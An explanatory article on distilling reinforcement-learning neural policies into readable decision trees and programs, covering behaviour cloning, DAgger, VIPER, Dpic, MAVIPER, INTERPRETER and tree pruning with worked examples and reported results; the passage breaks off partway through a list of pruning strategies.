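# Distilling neural reinforcement learning policies into decision trees and programs

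## What it means to turn a neural policy into a tree or a program

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Many agents store what they have learned in a neural network, as thousands of numbers with no stated reasons for the agent's actions. One response is policy distillation, in which a researcher fits a simpler policy, called the surrogate, to imitate the trained network, called the teacher. The surrogate is a decision tree, a short program or a formula that a person can read from beginning to end.

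People build surrogates either to replace the network or to explain it. A tree can be an excellent replacement for a network but explain it poorly. The two aims are easy to confuse because the same tree may serve both.

### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of possible states of the environment, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart must keep a pole balanced, a state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two actions are pushing the cart left and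 pushing it right. Each step with the pole still up earns a reward of one.

A policy, written π, is a rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. The return is the total reward that a policy collects in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. Training aims at a policy whose expected return is as high as possible. The value of a state, V(s), is the return to expect when starting from s and following the policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the return to expect after taking action a in state s, whatever the policy would have done there, and following the policy from then on. Comparing the Q-values of two actions in a state therefore gives the price of choosing the worse one.

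A neural policy uses a neural network to map observations to actions. The network receives the observation as a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every number by a weight, adds the products and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs. The last layer produces a score for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. In a deep Q-network, these scores are estimates of Q-values. In other designs, they represent probabilities, or the network directly outputs a quantity such as a steering angle.

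In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) trained CartPole networks with four inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs. Each network has 4,610 weights and offsets. A rule like "if the pole is swinging to the right, push right" isn't stored in any one place among them. The effect of any one weight depends on the others and on which units are active in the present state. A person could work out one action by hand and still have little idea what the network does in the next state. Kohler and colleagues also distilled trees for the same task that apply at most two tests before choosing an action. A typical tree scored 185 out of a possible 200, and the best scored 200. Most of the trees use little besides the pole's angular velocity.

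### A world with four cells

The same paper contains an example small enough to check by hand. An agent moves right, left, up or down on a square board of four cells. Its position is given by two coordinates, x and y, each either 0.5 or 1.5. The goal is the cell at the bottom right. Every action taken in the goal cell earns a reward of 1 and leaves the agent there, and every other action earns 0. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. Episodes start in any of the four cells with equal probability.

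One test is enough to act optimally here. The agent goes right if x is at most 1 and down otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and each step of delay before the rewards start multiplies that value by 0.99.

| Cell | x, y | Is x ≤ 1? | Action | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.5, 1.5 | yes | right | moves to top right | 98.01 |
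| Top right | 1.5, 1.5 | no | down | moves to the goal | 99 |
| Bottom left | 0.5, 0.5 | yes | right | moves to the goal | 99 |
| Bottom right (goal) | 1.5, 0.5 | no | down | stays, earns 1 | 100 |

The average over the four starting cells is about 99.0. No policy can do better, since the agent always takes a shortest route. A policy that goes right everywhere averages only 49.75, because an agent that starts in the top row never reaches the goal. In the top right cell, going down has a Q-value of 99, while going right, into the wall, has a Q-value of 98.01, because the agent loses one step and then recovers.

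As a decision tree, the rule looks like this:

```
         x ≤ 1 ?
        /       \
      yes        no
      /            \
   right          down
```

As a program, it looks like this:

```
if x <= 1:
    action = "right"
else:
    action = "down"
```

Each internal node of a tree, including the root at the top, holds a test, which here compares one feature of the state with a threshold. Each leaf holds an action. To choose an action, one starts at the root and follows the test results down to a leaf. The tree's depth is the largest number of tests on any path from the root to a leaf, and its node count is the total number of tests and leaves. A tree with one test and two leaves therefore has depth one and three nodes.

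A tree's depth and node count affect its readability in different ways. A full tree of depth ten has 2,047 nodes, but working out its action in a given state takes at most ten tests. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses computer scientist Zachary Lipton's distinction between two kinds of "simulatability": how hard it is for a person to work out a single action, and how hard it is to read the whole policy. A very deep tree can be harder to read as a whole than a compact neural network.

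Some controllers have to output a quantity, and a choice from a short list of actions will not do. A program can then hold a formula where the tree above holds "right" or "down". Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, obtained this one for the acceleration of a simulated racing car:

acceleration = 3.97 × (0.44 − r) + 0.01 × (sum of 0.44 − r over the last five readings) + 48.79 × (r′ − r)

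Here r is the latest reading of the engine-speed sensor and r′ is the reading before it. The target is 0.44. The formula increases acceleration when engine speed is below the target, adds a little more if it has been below the target for some time, and reduces acceleration when engine speed is already rising. This is a proportional-integral-derivative controller. The complete program uses this formula when the car is almost exactly on the centre line of the track, and the same formula with a target of 0.40 everywhere else. It uses two of the 29 available sensors. A reader can easily see that the program lowers its target engine speed when the car is off centre, and can change that by editing a number.

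### Replacing a network and explaining it

People distill a network for three common reasons, each with its own standard of success: to run the readable policy in its place, to prove something about the policy that runs, and to find out how the network behaves.

A surrogate that will run in the network's place should be judged by the return it earns under the conditions in which it will work, even if it acts differently from the network. The four-cell world has a second optimal one-test tree: if y is at most 1, go right; otherwise go down. Suppose the network behaves like this second tree. The tree that tests x takes a different action in the top left cell and in the goal cell, so action agreement, the share of states in which surrogate and teacher choose the same action, is 50 per cent when each cell counts once. It still earns exactly the same return, so return parity is perfect and the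 tree has no fault as a replacement. The people who maintain the system may also want to be able to understand and edit the policy. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents this as an advantage of its method, INTERPRETER, which produces editable tree programs that match their teachers' performance.

When the goal is to prove a property of a controller, such as that it never loses a game or always brings a system back to balance, success means that the property holds for the surrogate, given a stated model of the environment. The surrogate must also earn a decent return, since a controller can be provably safe without doing its task. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) argue in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* that verifying such properties for a neural network is usually very slow and sometimes infeasible.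 A tree is easier to verify because it divides the state space into regions with one action each, a structure that existing checking tools handle well. The proof does not extend to the network unless the two policies are shown to agree on every input the property covers. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls copies that reproduce the teacher exactly "faithful surrogates" and describes a method for producing them from random forests and similar collections of trees. A tree distilled from sampled actions of a neural policy has no such guarantee, so the safe course is to run the tree rather than the network.

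Explanation is the most demanding aim because the surrogate has to act as the network does, including its mistakes. If a driving network brakes for no good reason in some rare state and the tree doesn't, the tree is a worse explanation of the network even though it drives better. A good average return will not reveal this mismatch.

In ordinary prediction tasks, a model's accuracy can differ substantially from its fidelity to the network it imitates. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik extracted trees from classification networks and measured both accuracy (how often each tree was right) and fidelity (how often it agreed with its network). On a heart-disease data set, the tree was right in 81.8 per cent of test cases and agreed with its network in 94.1 per cent. On a set of DNA sequences, the figures were 87.6 per cent for accuracy and 85.7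 per cent for fidelity. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied a linear model trained to imitate a network that predicts medical insurance costs. This surrogate captured 92 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs but only 67 per cent of the variation in the actual costs. The network itself captured 87 per cent of the variation in costs, and a linear model fitted directly to the data captured 78 per cent, so the surrogate had lost the network's advantage over a simple linear model despite imitating the network closely. These tasks involve single predictions, where errors cannot build up from step to step as they can for an agent, but the two scores are not interchangeable in reinforcement learning either. *ReShap* (2026), which distils game-playing networks into trees and linear models, therefore reports action agreement separately from return.

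A tree can match a network's action in every state checked and still compute it differently. Suppose a network for the four-cell world goes right whenever x + 0.1y is at most 1.1, and down otherwise. In the four cells that sum is 0.55, 0.65, 1.55 and 1.65, so the network takes the same actions as the tree that tests x. The tree suggests that y plays no part in the decision, but the network does use y, and placing an agent between the cell centres might reveal this. Matching behaviour is evidence about what the network does in the states checked, but a claim about how it computes those actions needs evidence from inside the network, such as the effect of changing its internal activations.

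### Where the idea comes from

Distilling policies into trees and programs draws on two older lines of work, model compression and imitation learning. In model compression, a small model learns to reproduce a large one. Craven and Shavlik were extracting trees from networks in the mid-1990s. Rich Caruana and collaborators later compressed ensembles of models into single models that took less computation to run, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed the idea further in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, calling it distillation. In imitation learning, an agent learns from a demonstrator. Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, logged people flying a simulated aircraft, grew a decision tree from the logs and turned the tree into an autopilot. In 2018, two papers combined these approaches by using a neural policy as the demonstrator. Bastani and colleagues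 introduced VIPER, which extracts trees, and Verma and colleagues searched for programs. Trees have been more popular since. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 34 works that fit a surrogate to a policy, 17 with trees and five with programs, from a literature search that ended in 2024.

Surveys disagree on how to classify these methods. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, separate "intrinsic" models, which are understandable by construction, from "post-hoc" ones, which are built after training to explain an opaque model. They class the programs of Verma and colleagues as intrinsic, while Saulières lists the same programs as surrogates for an opaque policy. Both classifications are defensible, because a program that drives a car is its own explanation, but it is a hypothesis about the network if the network drives instead.

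## Extracting a decision tree by imitation

The simplest way to get a surrogate tree is behaviour cloning, which means running the teacher, recording its action in each state it visits, and fitting a tree to the record. This is an ordinary classification problem, with the visited states as examples and the teacher's actions as labels. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) applies behaviour cloning to a team of communicating agents and fits a separate tree for each agent. The data are 100,000 observation-action pairs from 1,000 episodes, and each observation is a list of 50 numbers. With depth limited to 15, a tree has about 1,800 tests.

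### How CART grows a tree

Most of this work fits its trees with CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. CART starts with all the examples at the root, tries each feature with each useful threshold, and keeps the test that best separates the actions from one another. It repeats this within each of the two resulting groups until a group contains only one action or the tree reaches a size limit. Each leaf takes the most common action among its examples. If the actions are quantities, CART chooses the tests that most reduce the squared error, and each leaf holds the average of its examples' actions.

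"Best separates" needs a measure, and *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) explains why counting mistakes is a poor one. Suppose 100 states reach a node, and the teacher goes right in 75 of them and left in 25. A test sends 40 states to one side, all of them "right", and 60 to the other, of which 35 are "right" and 25 "left". The tree would still answer "right" on both sides, so it makes 25 mistakes with or without the test. But the test is useful because it settles one side and makes the other easier to split further. CART therefore normally uses Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each action. Here the impurity falls from 0.375 to a weighted average of 0.292, so CART scores the test as an improvement.

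CART never revises a test it has chosen. The tree it returns is usually good, but there may be a better one of the same size.

### How small errors grow

A cloned surrogate learns only from states that the teacher visits. After a mistake, the agent may land in a state unlike any of the training examples, where the surrogate's action is little better than a guess and another mistake is likely.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give two examples of cloned controllers failing in situations that were missing or rare in their training data. For the game Super Mario Bros., they cloned a planning program that could simulate the game exactly. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the data never showed Mario standing right up against one. The cloned controller often ran him up against an obstacle,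 where he stayed stuck. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, they cloned a human driver on a track with open edges. More laps of data did not reduce the number of falls, because the driver's laps were all much alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. Both controllers were linear models, but the failures came from the data, so a tree trained on the same data would have the same problem.

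Let ε be the probability that the surrogate disagrees with the teacher in the states the teacher visits, let T be the number of steps in an episode, and suppose that a step can lose at most one point. The shortfall is the teacher's return minus the surrogate's. For behaviour cloning, Ross and colleagues give the bound

shortfall ≤ T²ε

and note that in some environments the loss really does grow with the square of T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) has a short informal argument for the square. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the agent is lost from then on, it forfeits the remaining T − t + 1 steps. With one mistake per thousand states and 200 steps, the expected loss is about 19 points, although the expected number of mistakes along the teacher's own path is only 0.2. Doubling the episode to 400 steps raises the loss to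 about 71.

More recent theory is more favourable to cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the loss need only grow in proportion to T if the teacher is deterministic, the learner uses the same policy at every step, and training minimises the logarithmic loss (a penalty on the probability that the learner gives to the teacher's action). The main result also assumes that the learner could in principle copy the teacher exactly. A tree small enough to read almost never can, so the old worry about cloning still applies to small trees. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that cannot copy the teacher exactly. They make some mistakes that neither more data nor more computation can remove, and they have to interact with the environment to find out which of these harm performance.

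### Letting the surrogate act and the teacher label

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows.

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a first surrogate to them.
2. Run the surrogate and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each of those states with the action the teacher would have taken there, and add the pairs to the data already collected.
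4. Fit a new surrogate to all the data, and go back to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the surrogate that does best in validation.

If the surrogate gets Mario stuck against an obstacle, the next training set includes that position, labeled with the teacher's action for getting out. On the kart track, with one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the DAgger controller never fell off after 15 rounds. The teacher can also share control in the early rounds, when a poor surrogate would otherwise waste time in irrelevant states. In Mario, where a full stage was about 4,200 to 4,300 long, halving the teacher's share of control each round gave an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the surrogate took full control after the first round. A neural network is a convenient teacher because it can label any number of states.

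DAgger's bound is

shortfall ≤ uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy the learner could have chosen, averaged over the states collected in all rounds, and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the shortfall grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can lose the reward for the rest of the episode, as when the pole falls in CartPole, u is about as large as T and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

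### Weighting states by what a mistake costs

DAgger penalizes every disagreement with the teacher equally. But a small tree can't match its teacher in every state, and some errors reduce the return much more than others. Bastani and colleagues observed that a deep Q-network can already measure this difference, because its Q-values estimate the expected return of each action in each state. In Q-DAgger, their variant of DAgger, the loss in state s is V(s) − Q(s, a), where a is the surrogate's action and V and Q are the teacher's value functions. Summed over the states that the surrogate visits, this loss equals the surrogate's shortfall in return relative to the teacher.

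That loss is hard to minimise directly. Q-DAgger replaces it with a cruder one that is never smaller, in which any disagreement in a state costs as much as the worst action available there:

w(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a)

Two invented states, with three actions each, show the effect.

| State | Q-values | V(s) | Lowest Q-value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9.9, 9.8 | 10 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 10, 0, 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

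The choice of action hardly matters in state A. State B is critical, and its weight is 50 times as large. If the data contain 1,000 examples like A and 20 like B, the two groups have the same total weight when the tree is fitted, although examples like B make up only 2 per cent of the data.

VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction) is the version of Q-DAgger for decision trees. In full:

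```
data = empty
policy[0] = teacher
for i = 1 to N:
    run policy[i-1] for M episodes and record each state s
    label each s with the teacher's action and add the pair to data
    draw a new training set from data, choosing each pair
        with probability proportional to w(s)
    policy[i] = the tree that CART fits to the new training set
return the best of policy[1] ... policy[N] in validation
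```

The resampling step lets VIPER use CART unchanged. A pair from state B is 50 times as likely to enter the new training set as a pair from state A, so an ordinary count of mistakes on that set reflects the weights, on average. A state where all actions have the same Q-value has weight zero and is never sampled.

Many teachers have no Q-function. Policy-gradient methods, for instance, train a network that outputs a probability for each action. For these teachers, Bastani and colleagues replace the Q-value with the logarithm of the probability. The "maximum entropy" formulation of reinforcement learning justifies this substitution. If the teacher gives three actions the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the gap between the highest and lowest logarithms is about 4.6. For 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, it is about 0.03. The weight therefore measures how strongly the teacher prefers one action to another.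 If training did not follow the maximum entropy formulation, a strong preference may not mean that the choice of action greatly affects the return.

Other substitutes can rank states differently. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) reimplements VIPER for such a teacher and uses the gap between the two highest action scores. A third state, with action values 10, 9.9 and 0, has a weight of 10 under VIPER's rule because one action is disastrous, but only 0.1 under the top-two rule because the most likely mistake, choosing the second-best action, does little harm.

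Continuous actions also make VIPER's weight hard to compute, because there is no short list of actions over which to take the lowest Q-value. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) instead multiplies the squared error in each imitated action by a weight that depends on the return recorded for that state and action, so errors on high-value actions count more in training the surrogate. Unlike VIPER's weight, this one can be high in states where the choice of action makes little difference to the return.

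### What the performance bound covers

For Q-DAgger, Bastani and colleagues prove that with high probability one of the policies it produces satisfies

shortfall ≤ Tε_w + a term that is constant apart from logarithms

where ε_w is the average weighted loss of the best policy available, again over the states from all rounds. The factor u has gone. It has not vanished altogether, since the weights inside ε_w can be as large as u, but now they count only where the policy makes mistakes.

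Suppose an episode has 200 steps worth a point each, and one wrong action can forfeit everything, so u is 200. If the best available policy disagrees with the teacher in 1 per cent of states, DAgger's bound on the shortfall, leaving out the constants, is 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400. This is useless because the episode is worth only 200. Q-DAgger's bound is 200 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.4 if all the disagreements fall in states with weight 0.2, but it is also 400 if they all fall in states with weight 200. The improvement therefore depends on the policy being right in critical states. Bastani and colleagues also construct an environment where a policy can match the teacher almost everywhere and earn nothing.

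This guarantee does not cover decision trees. The proof needs a learning method whose choices, over many rounds, do nearly as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight. The known methods of that kind need a convex loss, which has no local minima worse than the global one, and a decision tree's loss is not convex in its thresholds and choice of features. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this and call their use of CART a heuristic, so the case for VIPER rests on experiments. Later accounts sometimes overstate the guarantee. For example, *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) summarises VIPER's procedure as guaranteed to find a surrogate that performs well, which is too strong for trees.

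### Tree sizes and returns

The best-known of these experiments, from 2018, used the Atari game Pong. The teacher was a deep Q-network that played from the screen image and always achieved the maximum score of 21. The trees received seven numbers extracted from the image, describing the position and motion of the ball and the paddle. With 80 rounds of 10 episodes each, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that also averaged 21 over 50 games. Bastani and colleagues then used VIPER and, separately, DAgger with equal weights to look for the smallest tree that reached each of several scores.

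| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

On a cart-pole task where the cart also had to move to the right, a tree with 3 nodes scored the full 200 points. The policy for the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with continuous actions, was much harder to compress. Its tree scored 4,014, or 96 per cent of the network's 4,189, but needed 9,757 nodes, which is too many for a person to read.

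Later tests confirm that the difficulty of the task matters a great deal. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) distilled trees of up to 1,024 leaves, about a fifth as many as the 2018 half-cheetah tree had. They performed about as well as their teachers in most environments but much worse on the half-cheetah and Walker2D, another simulated walker. On LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, the tree did much better than its teacher, possibly because the network had overfitted. In *DiPRL* (2026), by contrast, VIPER scored 164 points on LunarLander and its teacher scored 283. VIPER also did worse than its teacher on DoorKey, a grid puzzle in which the agent must fetch a key to open a door, scoring 0.55 to the teacher's 0.97. On CartPole it matched the teacher. The teachers in *DiPRL* were policy-gradient networks, which do not supply the Q-values that VIPER's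 weights require. This may explain part of the gap.

The evidence that the weights help is weaker for very small trees. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) compared VIPER with plain DAgger on control tasks and grid worlds and found that VIPER earned no higher return when trees were small enough to interpret. This is consistent with the Pong result, which held the score fixed and compared tree sizes that ran into the thousands of nodes. But the tenfold reduction in tree size in Pong is not a general property of the method. Better weights also cannot help where imitation is the wrong goal. As *SPOT* (2025) points out, the best small tree may behave differently from the best network, and a teacher that breaks ties arbitrarily gives the tree needless detail to copy.

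### Trees for several agents

VIPER assumes one agent. In a team, each agent's best action depends on what the others do, and trees that imitate their own teachers well may still work badly together. Suppose two defenders must cover two targets, and each teacher network has learned to take the target its partner leaves open. If both trees simplify their teachers' decisions in the same way, both defenders may head for the same target.

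Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, tested two extensions. IVIPER runs VIPER separately for each agent while the teacher networks control all the others, so no tree ever trains alongside its eventual partners. MAVIPER trains the team together and makes three changes:

- All the trees act at once when the algorithm collects data, so the data include the situations that their joint mistakes produce.
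- The weight of a state is the difference between the teacher's action and the agent's worst action, averaged over what the other agents might do. IVIPER computes it only for the case in which they act as their teachers would.
- The trees grow one level at a time, in turn. Before each new level, the algorithm predicts which examples the finished trees of the other agents will get right, and drops those on which too few agents would be correct. One agent's correct action is often of little use if its partners get theirs wrong.

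Milani and colleagues used three small simulated worlds and limited the trees to depth six. When one agent switched from its network to its MAVIPER tree, its team kept more than 75 per cent of its original performance in every world. Switching a whole team is a harder test. In the world with two targets, where an adversary tries to work out which one is real, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded in 77 per cent of episodes against a range of opponents, compared with 33 per cent for IVIPER's. Each MAVIPER defender relied mostly on features of a different target, while both IVIPER defenders concentrated on the real one, which also made it easier for the adversary to guess. MAVIPER also clearly outperformed IVIPER in a navigation task with three agents, but in a predator-and-prey game its advantage was significant in only two of the settings. Removing either the joint prediction or the new weight made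 the defenders worse.

Growing the trees jointly is slow. Chen and colleagues' HYDRAVIPER speeds this up by averaging the teachers' Q-values over the team and using the average to draw one training set for all the trees. Each tree can then be trained separately, because the shared set emphasizes the states that matter to the team. The method also collects fewer episodes early on, when the trees are still far from their final behaviour, and uses its validation episodes on the most promising trees. On standard multi-agent benchmarks and in simulated traffic-signal control, it matched the performance of the best earlier methods in a fraction of their running time.

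### Scoring every action

VIPER's weight depends on the worst action in a state, but when CART fits the resampled data, it treats the tree's action only as right or wrong. In the state with values 10, 9.9 and 0, choosing the 9.9 action is therefore penalised as much as choosing the 0 action. Li and colleagues identify a second fault, which matters more for explanation. DAgger and VIPER add states that the surrogate reached but the teacher might never reach. These states influence the shape of the tree, which may then include tests that are irrelevant to the network's normal behaviour.

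Their method, Dpic, uses the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is zero for the teacher's best action and negative for worse ones. It relies on a standard identity, in which the surrogate's expected return equals the teacher's plus the discounted sum of the advantages of the surrogate's actions in the states the surrogate visits. Dpic therefore chooses tests and leaf actions to lose as little advantage as possible. However, it uses the teacher's recorded states instead of the surrogate's, which the identity requires. This substitution is reasonable if the two policies visit similar states, which is more likely for a large tree than for a small one. For small trees, Li and colleagues add a penalty for each disagreement with the teacher to keep the two policies close.

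Li and colleagues compared four variants of Dpic with behaviour cloning, a tree fitted to the Q-values, and VIPER without its repeated data collection, using three classic control tasks and six limits on tree size. A variant of Dpic had the highest return in 15 of the 18 combinations. That count slightly overstates Dpic's advantage, because the comparison included four variants of it and only three other methods, and because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the returns. Some of the margins are also small. In CartPole with a size limit of 7, the penalised variant averaged 194.0, compared with 181.2 for VIPER without repeated collection and 167.8 for cloning.

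The Pong experiment better illustrates the difference between replacing a network and explaining it. With trees limited to a size of 80, Dpic and the full VIPER earned similar returns. Li and colleagues also measured the statistical distance between the distribution of states each tree visited and the teacher's, which is zero when the two are identical. The distance was 0.087 for Dpic and 0.345 for VIPER, so VIPER's tree played about as well as Dpic's but less like the network. When Li and colleagues trained VIPER on the teacher's games alone, its states came closer to the teacher's, but its score fell from 21 to −7.6. VIPER's repeated data collection therefore made it play better but less like the teacher, a tradeoff that Dpic largely avoided in this game.

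### Working from recorded experience

Throughout training, DAgger and VIPER need the teacher and a simulator or real system for running the surrogate. Sometimes neither is available. A bank may have logs from a trading agent but no way to replay the market's reactions, and operators are unlikely to let an unfinished surrogate control a real machine. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, extract a surrogate from a fixed set of the teacher's trajectories. Besides states and actions, the records must include the teacher's Q-values for all actions or some other estimate of the advantage.

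Their surrogate is a linear policy, not a tree. Each action gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the features of the state, and a higher score means a higher probability. Training by gradient ascent increases

expected advantage − η × (squared difference between the surrogate's and the teacher's action probabilities)

The first term focuses training on the decisions that affect return, the second is ordinary imitation, and η sets the balance between them. The formula comes from a lower bound on the surrogate's return, in which the difference between the policies is multiplied by γ/(2(1 − γ)³). For a discount factor of 0.99, this coefficient is 495,000, so the bound gives almost no information about the return of an actual surrogate. Dispoto and colleagues use it to guide the form of the objective and set η by hand, to 0.01 or 0.001 in the control experiments.

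In the first experiment, a deep Q-network balanced a pole by choosing among 100 actions, many of which had the same effect. Cloning alone came close to the teacher. Adding the advantage term raised the average return and made it less variable over six runs, because the surrogate no longer had to copy the teacher's choice among equivalent actions. The data came from as few as three recorded trajectories. In the second task, a car had to build momentum to escape a valley. Small errors do little harm in this task, and cloning alone was enough.

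The third teacher traded a financial asset using features of the order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. It was a set of boosted trees, not a neural network, but it was similarly hard to read because most of its many features appeared important. The linear surrogate reduced its behaviour to one rule: buy when the volume on offer at the best buying price exceeds the volume at the best selling price, and sell short when the reverse is true. In a simulation without transaction costs, the surrogate made a satisfactory profit compared with its teacher.

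## Choosing the tree's inputs and keeping it small enough to read

Dispoto and colleagues could describe their trading surrogate in one sentence because traders already understood its inputs, the volumes on offer at the best prices. A tree's readability also depends on its inputs. An Atari screen has 33,600 pixels, and a reader learns nothing about the game from a test such as "is pixel 12,040 brighter than 96?" Most researchers therefore give the tree a short list of meaningful numbers, such as joint angles for a robot or object positions for a video game.

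### What the inputs leave out

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* took the object positions for its Atari experiments from OCAtari, a tool that reads them from the game's memory. The inputs include previous positions, so a tree can work out how fast an object is moving.

Using object positions as inputs makes the tree readable by moving part of the decision out of it. A test on the distance to a shark requires another program to find the shark first, and the tree does not show how that program does it. In a game, the program can read the shark's exact position from memory. On a real machine with a camera, it would probably be a neural network, which would make errors of its own.

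The tree also cannot use anything the extractor omits. An agent needs the oxygen level in the submarine game Seaquest and the positions of the walls in Ms. Pac-Man, but some extractors treat walls as background. If the teacher plays from the screen and surfaces when oxygen runs low, a tree without the oxygen gauge can only link surfacing to some other feature that happens to change at the same time. The tree might still play tolerably, but someone reading it would be misled about why the teacher surfaces.

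Hand-made features have a similar drawback. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that readers can understand a model's parts only if they understand each input, which counts against heavily engineered features. A feature that combines six sensor readings may shorten the tree, but the reader then has to understand that feature. Lipton also warns that an input's apparent role depends on the model's other inputs. For example, vaccination can seem to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the other inputs show who is old or has a weak immune system.

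### Straight and slanted boundaries

The next choice is how each test may use the inputs. Suppose a state has two features, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and the teacher brakes when x + y is at most 1 and accelerates otherwise. An oblique tree, whose tests compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, needs only one test to represent this policy. An axis-aligned tree, whose tests each look at one feature, can only divide the unit square of states with vertical and horizontal lines, so it has to approximate the line x + y = 1 with a staircase. With k tests, the best staircase misclassifies 1/(2(k + 1)) of the square.

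| Tests | Leaves | Share of the square with the wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 4 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 10 | 5% |
| 49 | 50 | 1% |

Slanted boundaries are common because many decisions depend on how two quantities compare. In Pong, for example, a player moves the paddle according to whether it is above or below the ball. But a weighted sum of ten features is hard to put into words, so an oblique tree, which splits on such sums, may be shorter without being easier to read.

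Continuous actions raise the same problem at the leaves. If the teacher applies a force of 1 − x − y, a tree with a constant in each leaf has to approximate the slope in steps, even if its tests are oblique. A single leaf containing the formula is exact and needs no tests. The drawback of using formulas is that the reader has to interpret one in every leaf instead of a number.

### INTERPRETER

INTERPRETER, the method from the Atari experiments above, allows only one kind of oblique test, on the difference between two features. Many of these differences are easy to interpret, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's height, which is a distance, or an object's position minus its previous position, which is a speed. However, INTERPRETER cannot express x + y ≤ 1 in one test, because it uses a sum.

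INTERPRETER adds the difference between every pair of features to the data as a new feature, then runs CART with a limit on the number of leaves. Seaquest's 172 features give 14,706 pairs, and in games of this size the computer ran out of memory. INTERPRETER therefore first drops features that never change, which leaves 54 features and 1,431 pairs in Seaquest. Finally, it writes the tree as a Python program of if-else statements and merges redundant branches.

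Programs with as few as 16 nodes outperformed their teachers on classic control tasks and in three Atari games. With 64 nodes, they matched or beat their teachers in six of eight Atari games. Axis-aligned trees scored far below the teachers in these games, even with many nodes. VIPER's weighting made little difference in Pong for trees of a given size, although Bastani and colleagues had found a difference in their own version of the game. On simulated robots, INTERPRETER matched the teachers for the half-cheetah and Swimmer but could not control Walker2D or Hopper, a one-legged jumper.

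The programs are short, but some of their tests are hard to interpret. One test in the Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's horizontal position from a shark's vertical position. Another program, distilled from an expert's rule for fertilising maize, subtracts the number of days since planting from a quantity of nitrogen. It reproduces the expert's actions exactly, but the expert surely did not reason that way.

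Because the output is ordinary code, people can edit it. The Seaquest agent collected divers but rarely brought them to the surface, since the game gives no points for each diver saved. The researchers added one rule to the top of a 32-node program that makes the submarine go up if it has a diver. The edited program saved at least one diver in 98.5 per cent of cases, up from 18.6 per cent. In Tennis, where no program of up to 64 nodes matched the teacher, they distilled a 32-node program for each side of the net and added a test to choose between them. The combined program beat the single 64-node program. It is also an oblique tree of about the same size, so the single program fell short partly because CART had missed a better tree, not only because of the size limit.

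### Cutting back a finished tree

A leaf limit stops a tree from growing too large, whereas pruning shortens a tree that already exists. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* compares three strategies in ten environments:

- Maximum-depth pruning replaces everything below a chosen depth with leaves, each holding the most common action among its examples.
- Maximum-impurity pruning turns a node into a leaf if nearly all its examples have the same action.
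- Decision-tree adaptive constrained pruning (DACP) runs the tree, counts how often the agent reaches each node, and removes the least-visited nodes in batches.

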